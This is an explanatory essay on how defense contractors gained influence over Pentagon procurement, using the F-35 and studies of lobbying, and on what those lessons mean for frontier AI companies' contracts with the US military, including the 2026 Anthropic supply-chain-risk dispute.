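# Lessons from Defense Procurement Lobbying for AI Companies' Ties to the State

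## How does weapons buying give sellers influence?

Defense procurement is government buying of goods and services for the military, mainly weapons, software and research. In the United States, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) buys mostly from private companies. It plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion in its costliest weapon programs, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Officials and weapons makers have worked closely together since the Second World War, and historians, economists and auditors have extensively documented how that closeness affected prices, estimates of foreign threats, weapons tests and oversight.

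Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, have begun selling to the Pentagon. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts OpenAI, Google and xAI among the contractors. Whether the history of defense lobbying applies to them depends on how weapons makers gained their influence. Much of it came from the routine process of buying weapons.

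### The F-35, from stated need to upgrade

The F-35 Lightning II is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. It is the Pentagon's largest procurement program, and auditors have followed it since 2001.

A weapons program begins with a requirement, a statement of what the weapon must do. In the 1990s the military services wanted one fairly affordable stealth jet in three similar versions, for ordinary runways, vertical landing and aircraft carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). Officers write the requirement, but many of the engineers who know what can be built work for companies that hope to bid. Mistakes at this stage are expensive. Problems with the vertical-landing version delayed the whole program by three years and added $6.5 billion to its development cost.

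The rules for setting requirements have since changed, and companies now get involved earlier. For 22 years the services set requirements through a joint system. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its end in August 2025 and handed the job back to each service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Congress then created a faster process in which the Pentagon asks industry for solutions instead of prescribing a system to build, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*.

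The service then asks for funds, the Secretary of Defense and the White House settle the request, and Congress votes on it each year. GAO found that planners must secure long-range funding before anyone fully understands a program's technology, cost and schedule. Officials hurry to sign large development contracts, partly so that another program does not take the money. Early reviews rely on "paperwork and promises", and many of the promises come from the bidders.

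The government had the most bargaining power over the F-35 while companies were still competing for the contract. In November 1996 it narrowed three design teams to two, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and gave each a contract to build and fly two demonstration aircraft, so officials could compare working planes from competing companies. In October 2001 they chose Lockheed. *Lockheed-Martin Team Wins Joint Strike Fighter Competition* (Garamone, 2001) reported that Air Force Secretary Jim Roche called Lockheed the clear winner on a "best-value" basis. The article put development at $19 billion and the possible total at about $200 billion. From then on the Pentagon had only one supplier for an aircraft it plans to keep buying until the mid-2040s.

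In operational testing, which is separate from the maker's own trials, ordinary users try a weapon under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's test director, who is independent of the program's managers, let the F-35 start this stage in December 2018 with 873 unresolved deficiencies, 13 of them serious enough to affect safety or combat capability. More than 60 of the tests needed a government simulator that contained Lockheed software. Litigation over the rights to that software helped delay the simulator, so the Pentagon's testers could not finish evaluating the aircraft without the maker's code. The simulator tests ended in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then Lockheed had built more than 990 jets, which made it very hard for the Pentagon to act on poor test results.

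During production the two sides negotiate prices for one annual batch at a time. Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). In recent years the program had paid its contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, but a company could deliver up to 60 days late and still collect part of the money. The Air Force did exert some pressure by refusing new jets for a year from July 2023, and when it resumed accepting them it withheld $5 million per jet until an overdue computing upgrade was complete. But in August 2026 the upgrade was still not certified for combat, and jets from the previous two years could be used only for training, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026).

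The computing upgrade is part of Block 4, a larger modernization effort that the Pentagon began to meet threats that had appeared since it set the original requirements in 2000. Block 4 now costs over $6 billion more than first estimated and will finish at least five years late, with some capabilities put off to a future effort. In 2024 Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, then head of the program, described the reduced version as "what industry can actually deliver". The military was by then cutting its list of needs to fit what the companies could do, whereas in 1996 the companies had been competing to meet its needs.

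Sellers also gain influence through upkeep, where most of the money goes. F-35 staff told auditors for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) that the technical data they formally receive are often out of date, so they pay for access to the contractor's systems to see current data. Military mechanics cannot fix the jet's significant corrosion problems without contractor help because they lack the technical data. GAO urged the program to plan for this in 2014, but the program did not produce its plan until July 2025. Only about one F-35 in four can perform all its missions, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

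Estimates of the program's purchase cost rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012, $485 billion in 2023 and $536.3 billion in the latest Pentagon report. The increase isn't a measure of seller influence. The figures include inflation, and some of the recent growth is for extra spare parts and better equipment. GAO blames the earlier growth mainly on starting with too little knowledge and on building jets while still testing them. Both can raise costs without anyone overcharging. The program does show how much the government came to depend on one company.

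### Where the leverage comes from

The Pentagon is often the only customer for a fighter or a submarine. Companies that lose a contest cannot sell the design to anyone else, and some leave the business because they cannot afford to keep designers and factories idle until the next requirement, as the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) explains. The Pentagon therefore has to keep its suppliers in business if it wants a choice next time, which limits the power to dictate terms that a lone buyer has in textbook theory. "Preserving the industrial base" becomes a reason to sign a contract, apart from any need for the weapon.

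There are also very few suppliers left. At a Pentagon dinner in the fall of 1993, which the industry later called the Last Supper, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry told about two dozen defense executives that the Cold War's end would bring deep and lasting cuts in military spending. The companies then merged. By the Department of Defense's count, the number of main aerospace and defense contractors fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts the starting figure at "more than 75 firms", although both counts draw on the same 2002 government commission, so the figure probably depends on which firms are included. The five receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract dollars. Counts of suppliers by type of weapon are more reliable.

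| Weapon type | US suppliers, 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The budget cuts that Perry announced probably matter more than the dinner itself. Defense mergers ran at $10 to $11 billion a year when military spending fell, compared with $4.5 billion a year when it grew after the September 11 attacks. Studies have found no strong link between consolidation and higher program prices, so the effect on prices is less clear than critics tend to assume. The Pentagon worries more about fragile supply chains and weaker incentives to innovate. Even so, with three aircraft makers instead of eight, officials have fewer alternatives when one of them disappoints.

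Contracts add to the problem because nobody can foresee thirty years when writing one. The parties renegotiate the price, deadline or terms after the award, when one company already has the drawings, tools and experience. The Pentagon awards 50 to 60 percent of its contract dollars competitively, but only 15 to 40 percent of those for major weapons and equipment. In 2016, for example, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, which makes the F-35's existing engine, each received about $1 billion to develop a new one. The Air Force estimated that fitting either to the jet would cost $6 billion. In 2023 it dropped both and chose to upgrade the old engine, and Pratt & Whitney won that work without competition. The upgrade may well have been cheaper. An incumbent's advantage often saves the buyer money, but it also gives the seller leverage.

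Companies are also reluctant to set a fixed price for something nobody has built, so for development work the government often pays the seller's costs plus a fee. If a project with an expected cost of $100 million and a fixed fee of $8 million ends up costing $150 million, the government pays $158 million and the company still earns its $8 million. US law forbids a fee that rises as a percentage of cost, so overspending does not directly increase the company's profit. But it doesn't reduce the profit either, and it leaves the company with a larger staff and more know-how for the next bid.

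To protect itself when buying weapons, the government needs to know what they really cost, but the sellers hold that information. The Truth in Negotiations Act requires companies to disclose accurate cost data when they negotiate large contracts without competition. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 names the act as one to cut back because it slows contracts down. The department has a case, since major programs are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. But cutting back the act would leave the government knowing less about the costs behind the price.

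Sellers also gain influence from where weapons are built. Lockheed's main F-35 production line is in Fort Worth, Texas. Pratt & Whitney makes the engine in two Connecticut towns, and Rolls-Royce builds the vertical-lift system in Indianapolis. Members of Congress who think the jet costs too much still have to answer to voters who build it. Seven allied governments share the development cost, which gives the program a similar constituency abroad.

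### The iron triangle and Eisenhower's two warnings

Political scientists use the term "iron triangle" for the resulting alliance of a military service, the congressional committees that fund it, and its contractors. The service wants the weapon and argues for it with professional authority. The committees provide the money, and their members get jobs and bases for their districts. The contractors get the orders, and in return they supply technical knowledge, campaign donations and, for some officers, a second career. The triangle is called "iron" because outsiders, including presidents, find it hard to break into.

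Weapons buying gives sellers influence, but that influence has limits. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* describes civilian leaders, service chiefs, Congress and contractors as long-standing competitors for influence over decisions and money. On the F-35, Congress followed GAO's advice and made the Pentagon report the costs of the Block 4 upgrade separately, a change that neither the program office nor Lockheed had reason to welcome.

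President Dwight Eisenhower popularized the term "military-industrial complex" in his televised farewell address on January 17, 1961, three days before he left office. He said that the country had no arms industry until the Second World War, and that other manufacturers made weapons when they had to. Now it had a permanent arms industry, and three and a half million people worked directly in defense. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, he called this development an imperative need before urging his listeners to guard against the complex's "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". He named an alert and knowledgeable public as the safeguard and did not propose dismantling the industry.

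In the next, less quoted part of the speech, Eisenhower said that research had become costly and complex and that the federal government was paying for more and more of it. He saw a danger that federal money would come to dominate scholars, with government contracts replacing curiosity. He also warned of the reverse, that a "scientific-technological elite" could come to control what the government decides. That worry concerns a technology that so few people understand that everyone else has to take their word for what the state should do about it. It has little to do with factories and votes, and it applies to AI companies at least as well as to aircraft makers.

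The introduction to Eisenhower's *Farewell Address* (1961) on the site Teaching American History notes that critics can fault him for overlooking how his own nuclear weapons policy had contributed to the military-industrial complex. But as president he had also resisted pressure for even larger arms budgets.

### Favors, expertise or belief

"Sought or unsought" leaves open how the influence works. There are three main explanations, and they call for different remedies.

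The explanation that makes headlines is that companies buy favors. The plainest case is a quid pro quo, in which an official does a company a favor in exchange for a later reward such as a job. A conflict of interest falls short of that. It exists when someone's private stake could sway a judgment they make for the public, whether or not it does. A firm that advises on a requirement and then bids to fill it has an organizational conflict of interest. Much of the suspicion falls on the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between government posts and the companies that sell to government or are regulated by it. If this explanation is right, contracts should follow donations, lobbying and hiring, and rules on money and job moves should weaken sellers' influence.

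Sellers can gain influence without any dishonesty when the government depends on their expertise. Most of the F-35's history fits this pattern, including the simulator that needed Lockheed's code, the repairs that mechanics could not do, and the upgrade list cut to what industry could manage. An official who had never accepted a gift would have faced the same choices. On this account, banning gifts changes little, and it helps more for the government to have its own engineers, data and test ranges. Dependence on expertise also complicates the case against the revolving door, because someone who has worked for a contractor may be the only official involved who knows what a part should cost.

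Shared belief is the hardest form of influence to identify. Officers, officials and company engineers often train together, read the same intelligence and spend careers on the same problem, and they may sincerely agree that the danger is grave and the weapon essential. This can lead to threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. It can happen without anyone lying, and disclosure rules do not catch it because there is no payment to disclose. Agreement alone does not show threat inflation, since buyer and seller would also agree if the threat were real. The fairest check is to compare what they said with the evidence they had at the time, and then with what later came to light.

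Money, dependence on a company's information, and a shared outlook can each lead to capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. The sign of capture is that officials side with the company when its interests conflict with the public's; close cooperation alone is not enough. The cause can be very hard to identify, because one career can combine all three influences. A general who flew a company's aircraft for twenty years, relied on its data to defend the program before Congress, and then joined its board may have sided with it out of gratitude, ignorance of any alternative, or conviction.

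## How dependent are AI companies and the US government on each other?

The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin can hardly do without each other on the F-35. The Pentagon's ties to frontier AI companies are only a few years old, and the contracts are far smaller. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. By December 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with most of the leading American AI developers and was in court defending its decision to drop Anthropic. That dispute is the best evidence so far of how much each side needs the other.

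### The agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes of AI tools for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Anthropic's agreement was to last two years. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award as an other transaction agreement, a type of contract for prototypes that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules.

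The official announcements gave few details. The Intercept, a news outlet, sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies agreed to exchange information with the military. The Pentagon could give them datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would tell officials how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting it, join the military in simulated crises, and forecast the risks of their own future models. Google would also brief the military on how adversaries use AI.

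Any buyer of a new technology would want much of this. But a company that advises the military on how to adopt frontier AI and then sells it frontier AI has an organizational conflict of interest. The Pentagon also chose a type of contract that is exempt from most of the ordinary rules that might have limited this conflict.

The ties grew closer after the first year. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to let OpenAI engineers work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations abroad. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but its absence may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

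On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use products from seven companies on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI) and Reflection AI. Reflection had not yet announced a commercial product (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026), so the Pentagon was apparently willing to take a risk on an unproven company to have more suppliers to choose from. Staff reach the models through an internal portal called GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used by then.

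The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) involves no purchase. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The pact asks the companies for four layers of controls and auditing, some by outsiders, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Basu read it as a decision to let the industry regulate itself after an alarming run of safety failures. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start". Amodei signed it four days after a court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of his company.

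### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. The Pentagon's security agency gave it a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's terms were looser for military users than for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used Claude.

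In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, objected to how exceptions would work. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get one. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts.

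On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions because Claude was essential to national security.

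Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

OpenAI announced its own deal for the classified network that night. It said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some limits. Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have disagreed over whether the limits would be binding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic feared the Pentagon could set aside the proposed wording whenever it thought it necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised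 "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to existing Pentagon policy and weaker than the ban Anthropic wanted. OpenAI also said it disagreed with the designation.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic sued under each law in a different court, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under the older law, from 2010, was illegal. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, but the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, and Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing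 them in public. She also struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under a 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the newer law does not require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes how each new version behaves and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The judges also held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

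Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves any technology company uncertain about what it can safely write into a Pentagon contract.

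The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors supply for them, but under Lin's ruling it cannot bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

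### What each side stands to lose

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million of its July 2025 agreement with OpenAI in one year, that would be 0.4 percent of this revenue, or 0.2 percent a year if spread over two years. Lockheed Martin made 73 percent of its 2024 sales to the US government and nearly all the rest to customers abroad, according to its annual report. Lockheed would lose most of its business if the Pentagon stopped buying, while OpenAI could lose the agreement without much effect on its finances.

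The share is about the same for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue passed $47 billion in 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That total includes the money cloud companies keep from sales made through them, so it somewhat overstates what Anthropic earns.

But the 0.4 percent share covers only one agreement. It leaves out the May 2026 agreements, sales to civilian agencies, and the many contractors that build AI models into what they sell the government. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The company made this estimate for a lawsuit, so it may be high. Still, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar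 contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The government's power over an AI company thus comes mostly from outside the contract. Officials can grant or withhold the clearances needed for classified work, and they can restrict sales abroad. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both, Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt. He wrote that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government to a way around the models' safeguards. A month earlier Amazon had won a place on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Anthropic was absent. Federal support also matters for the data centers all these companies need, and Trump backed building more of them when he unveiled the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety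 pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

The companies can also withhold information and models from the government. They know more than officials do about what the next models will be able to do, and only they can supply those models. Replacing a supplier also takes time. Hegseth's order gave the military up to six months to stop using Claude, and US Central Command used Anthropic's model in its bombing of Iran despite the ban, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that The Intercept cited. But the switch was quick by the standards of weapons buying. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on a single provider, Fortune (2026) reported.

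Anthropic's strongest leverage was a model that nobody else had. Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, was so good at finding unknown software flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public. The National Security Agency began using it that month. The Defense Department was reportedly using it too, a few weeks after calling Anthropic a threat to national security. Such leverage probably lasts only as long as the company's lead over its competitors. For ordinary office and planning work, where several models would do, Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

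### The case for close ties and the case against

Advocates of partnership warn that the US could fall behind. The Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI said the government would lose ground to its rivals unless it moved quickly and worked with industry. That argument depends on how fast rivals are moving. A stronger argument, which does not depend on a race, is that officials need to understand AI in order to control it. The 2025 agreements gave the Pentagon a way to hear about new capabilities early and "avoid strategic surprise". Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before it gave anyone outside the company access. Without close ties to AI companies, the government might have learned about such a model only when everyone else did.

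There is also a democratic argument for state control, since voters choose the president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Katsas raised a related practical worry, the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down during an operation. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier.

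Thayer's argument is persuasive about who should decide, but it assumes that the law already sets adequate limits, which Anthropic disputed in the case of surveillance. If Congress had written clear rules on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could reasonably demand "all lawful uses," and a company's private limits would matter much less. Without such rules, a supplier's contract may be one of the few restraints, though a weak one because the Pentagon can find another supplier.

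Critics of close ties worry most about the government's reliance on companies for information. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She said their forecasts have contained little evidence and have emphasized dangers that suit the companies, such as an arms race. Outside assessment would fix part of this, but it would still depend on the companies' knowledge, since any assessor needs access to the models and the people who built them.

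Other critics worry about concentrated power. Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, argued that faster procurement would entrench a few large AI companies, because smaller ones could not afford to train competing models. He pointed to Boeing, whose troubles led Congress to consider what to do if a supplier of satellite launches and other essentials went bankrupt. Frazier wanted more competition for contracts and a rule that the military use only thoroughly tested models. The Pentagon has since moved somewhat toward more competition by signing seven companies, though nearly all of them are very large.

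The Anthropic case shows that partnership also exposes companies to pressure from the state, a danger Frazier did not emphasize. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures threatened to chill debate among the people best placed to see how the technology might go wrong. If engineers keep quiet for fear of losing federal business, officials will get worse advice, whichever party is in power.

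### Which defense lessons weaken

Several lessons from weapons buying apply poorly to AI because they depend on the seller having almost no other customers. The Pentagon needs to keep its weapons makers in business, but it does not need to do the same for OpenAI, which has a huge commercial market. An AI company also has less reason to press for a bigger military budget or defend a failing program, since it can sell its engineers' work elsewhere. AI has no obvious equivalent of the F-35 line in Fort Worth, because the military uses much the same models as everyone else and no town's economy depends on building them for the Pentagon.

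The lesson about being locked in to one supplier also applies less to AI. The Pentagon cannot replace the F-35's maker, but it moved most of its AI work off Claude in under four months. Switching could become harder as staff build more on particular models, and hundreds of thousands of AI agents were already running on GenAI.mil in May 2026. Engineers who work inside military commands will also learn things about those systems that a competitor would have to learn from scratch.

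Cost overruns are less of a worry too, at least for now. The Pentagon's award to OpenAI was for a fixed amount, so OpenAI should bear the cost if the work runs over. Officials can also compare the price with commercial prices for similar models, which they could never do for a stealth fighter. But the two sides have already begun renegotiating, and the 2025 agreements grew as they added deliverables. The government redacted the descriptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra work was worth what it cost.

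The government depends on the seller's knowledge as much when it buys AI as when it buys weapons, and the stakes may be higher. Lockheed's influence mainly affects how many jets the Pentagon buys and at what price. The government that buys from OpenAI and Anthropic also decides whether they may export their models, how strictly anyone must test them, and whether "police yourselves" remains the national policy. Those decisions are worth far more to the companies than $200 million. A company could give the Pentagon its models for free and still profit if it gained a say in the rules for the whole industry.

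Contract dollars are therefore a poor measure of influence in AI. They are a better measure in the weapons business, because companies there usually lobby to win contracts.

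## Do lobbying and donations win defense contracts?

Some defense contractors have bought favors outright. Randy "Duke" Cunningham, a California congressman, took campaign contributions and a 42-foot yacht from the contractor MZM in return for contracts, including a purchasing agreement worth $225 million. Prosecutors had a "bribe menu" that he wrote on his congressional stationery, and *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) reproduces it.

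Most companies seek influence legally, by hiring lobbyists to make their case to officials and members of Congress and by donating to campaigns through political action committees (PACs). Companies that do this win more contracts. Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov (2024), in *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, cite an estimate that each dollar of donations is associated with $410 more in federal awards. But large companies with good products tend to lobby a lot and win a lot of contracts, and a company that expects a big order has good reason to hire lobbyists to protect it. To separate influence from merit, economists look for sudden changes in the money available, or in a company's connections, that have nothing to do with the company's work.

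### The spending surge after September 11

Military spending jumped unexpectedly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Ağca and Igan (2023) found in *The Lion's Share* that during this increase, companies that lobbied got defense contracts about one third larger than those of companies that did not. Donations and well-connected boards had similar effects.

In an earlier draft, Ağca and Igan (2015) added up each company's contracts for the fiscal year that ended in September 2001 and for fiscal 2003, the first year whose budget officials drew up after the attacks. They compared defense contractors with companies that sold only to civilian agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, whose budgets the war should not have changed. Few companies in the data were politically active. Among those with defense contracts, 4 percent lobbied and 2 percent donated.

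In the published study, the gains among companies that lobbied went mainly to those with limited ability to support the Pentagon efficiently, and were concentrated in contracts that received less scrutiny. This is evidence against the idea that the companies that lobbied were better at supplying a war. If lobbying mostly helped the Pentagon find good suppliers, we would expect the opposite.

Even so, the study does not show that lobbying caused the larger contracts. The 2015 draft claimed that it did, on the grounds that nobody could have lobbied in anticipation of the attacks. The 2023 version rightly withdrew the claim. The attacks changed how much money was available, but they did not randomly determine which companies lobbied. The draft also measured lobbying over all of 2001, so some of the companies it counted may have hired lobbyists after the attacks because they could see that orders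 were coming. A summary of the research published by the Bank for International Settlements, *The Lion's Share* (2022), concludes that the pattern looks more like companies using politics to get a bigger share of the money, but that lobbyists may also have given officials useful information. Officials might well have wanted such information during a hurried military buildup.

### Bidding low and renegotiating

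Better causal evidence comes from cases where a politician dies or resigns suddenly. A company that supported the politician loses a connection overnight, while its costs and the quality of its work stay the same. In *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021) compared federal contracts around these events and found that connected companies bid low, then negotiated better amounts, deadlines and incentives after winning. The pattern held across industries and types of contract, so it isn't limited to weapons.

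In a hypothetical example, a connected company bids 100 for a job that will cost it 110, and wins because its rival bids 115. It would lose 10 at that price, but it has an 80 percent chance of later winning an increase of 30 for no extra work. Its expected price is therefore 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 124, which gives it an average profit of 14. The public can expect to pay 9 more than the rival bid, even though the records of the competition show that officials chose the cheapest offer.

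If the chance of an increase is one third, the company only breaks even. Between one third and one half, it makes a profit and the public still pays less than 115 on average. Above one half, the public pays more than that. An unconnected competitor with the same costs but only a 20 percent chance of an increase would lose 4 on average by bidding 100, so it could not afford to match the bid even if it were just as good at the work. If the rival in the example also had a one-in-three chance of the same increase, its expected price would be 125, and the connected company would be slightly cheaper. Connections therefore hurt the public only if they make an increase considerably more likely than it would be for other companies.

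Federal purchasing rules have long called this tactic "buying-in" and warned contracting officers about it. Contracts change enough after signing to leave plenty of room for it. In the 2016 draft, which covers 82,771 contracts with 931 companies from 2001 to 2010, the parties modified 73 percent of the contracts after signing, and the average contract grew from $4.0 million at signing to $12.1 million by the end. Some of that growth presumably paid for work the government decided to add.

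Unlike the 2021 paper, the draft tested for influence by comparing companies that had backed narrow election winners with companies that had backed narrow losers, since close elections are decided partly by chance. Having backed one more winner made a company 2.0 percent more likely to receive a contract, 1.9 percent more likely to get a later increase and 2.7 percent more likely to get a deadline extended. These effects are small, but they were 2.9 to 7 times larger when the politician sat on a committee that controls spending, as one would expect if the politician's help mattered.

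The draft found that connected companies' contracts were $11.7 million larger at signing, while the 2021 paper found that these companies made low opening bids. Both could be true, since the larger contracts may have been for bigger jobs. But the two versions agree only on what happens after signing, so I would trust the finding about renegotiation more than the one about low bids.

Renegotiation also has innocent causes. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* compared contracts with public buyers to similar contracts with private buyers. The public contracts changed more often, especially where elections were competitive. The proposed explanation is that officials with political opponents write rigid contracts to avoid accusations of favoritism, and rigid contracts need formal changes whenever circumstances shift. This explains much of the renegotiation in government work, but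 not why connected companies get better results from it.

Sudden deaths are also rare, which limits what researchers can learn from them. Jardine (2025) used the deaths of mayors to study town contracts and found little conclusive evidence, possibly because too few mayors had died. Investors, at least, behave as if connections are worth something. *The Value of Corporate Political Connections* (2018) found that when a member of Congress died suddenly, companies that had donated to that member lost an average of 0.60 percent of their stock market value within a week, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion.

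### Connected companies that lost

The decline of Curtiss-Wright suggests that a defense contractor needs a competitive product before its connections can help much. The company came out of the Second World War as one of the largest American military contractors. In 1948 the Air Force canceled its order for the company's F-87 fighter and chose a Northrop aircraft instead, and Curtiss-Wright soon left the airplane business. It then fell behind in jet engines too. Eugene Gholz (2000), in *The Curtiss-Wright Corporation and Cold War-Era Defense Procurement*, used the case to challenge the idea of a military-industrial complex, since the company was well connected but the services thought its products were worse. One company's history is not conclusive, and connections could still decide between two good designs.

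Lobbyists can also cancel each other out. When the Pentagon decided that the F-35 did not need a second type of engine, General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing one, and Pratt & Whitney made the existing one. All three companies sharply increased their lobbying. Congress argued for years over whether to fund the second engine, and the Pentagon ended the program in 2011.

Hot Air's opinion piece *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020) points out that pleas from contractors as a group also did not stop Congress from cutting the military budget deeply after the Vietnam War and again after the Cold War. Those cuts are a matter of record, and they are compatible with what Ağca and Igan found, since the start and end of wars can determine the size of the budget while lobbying affects who gets it.

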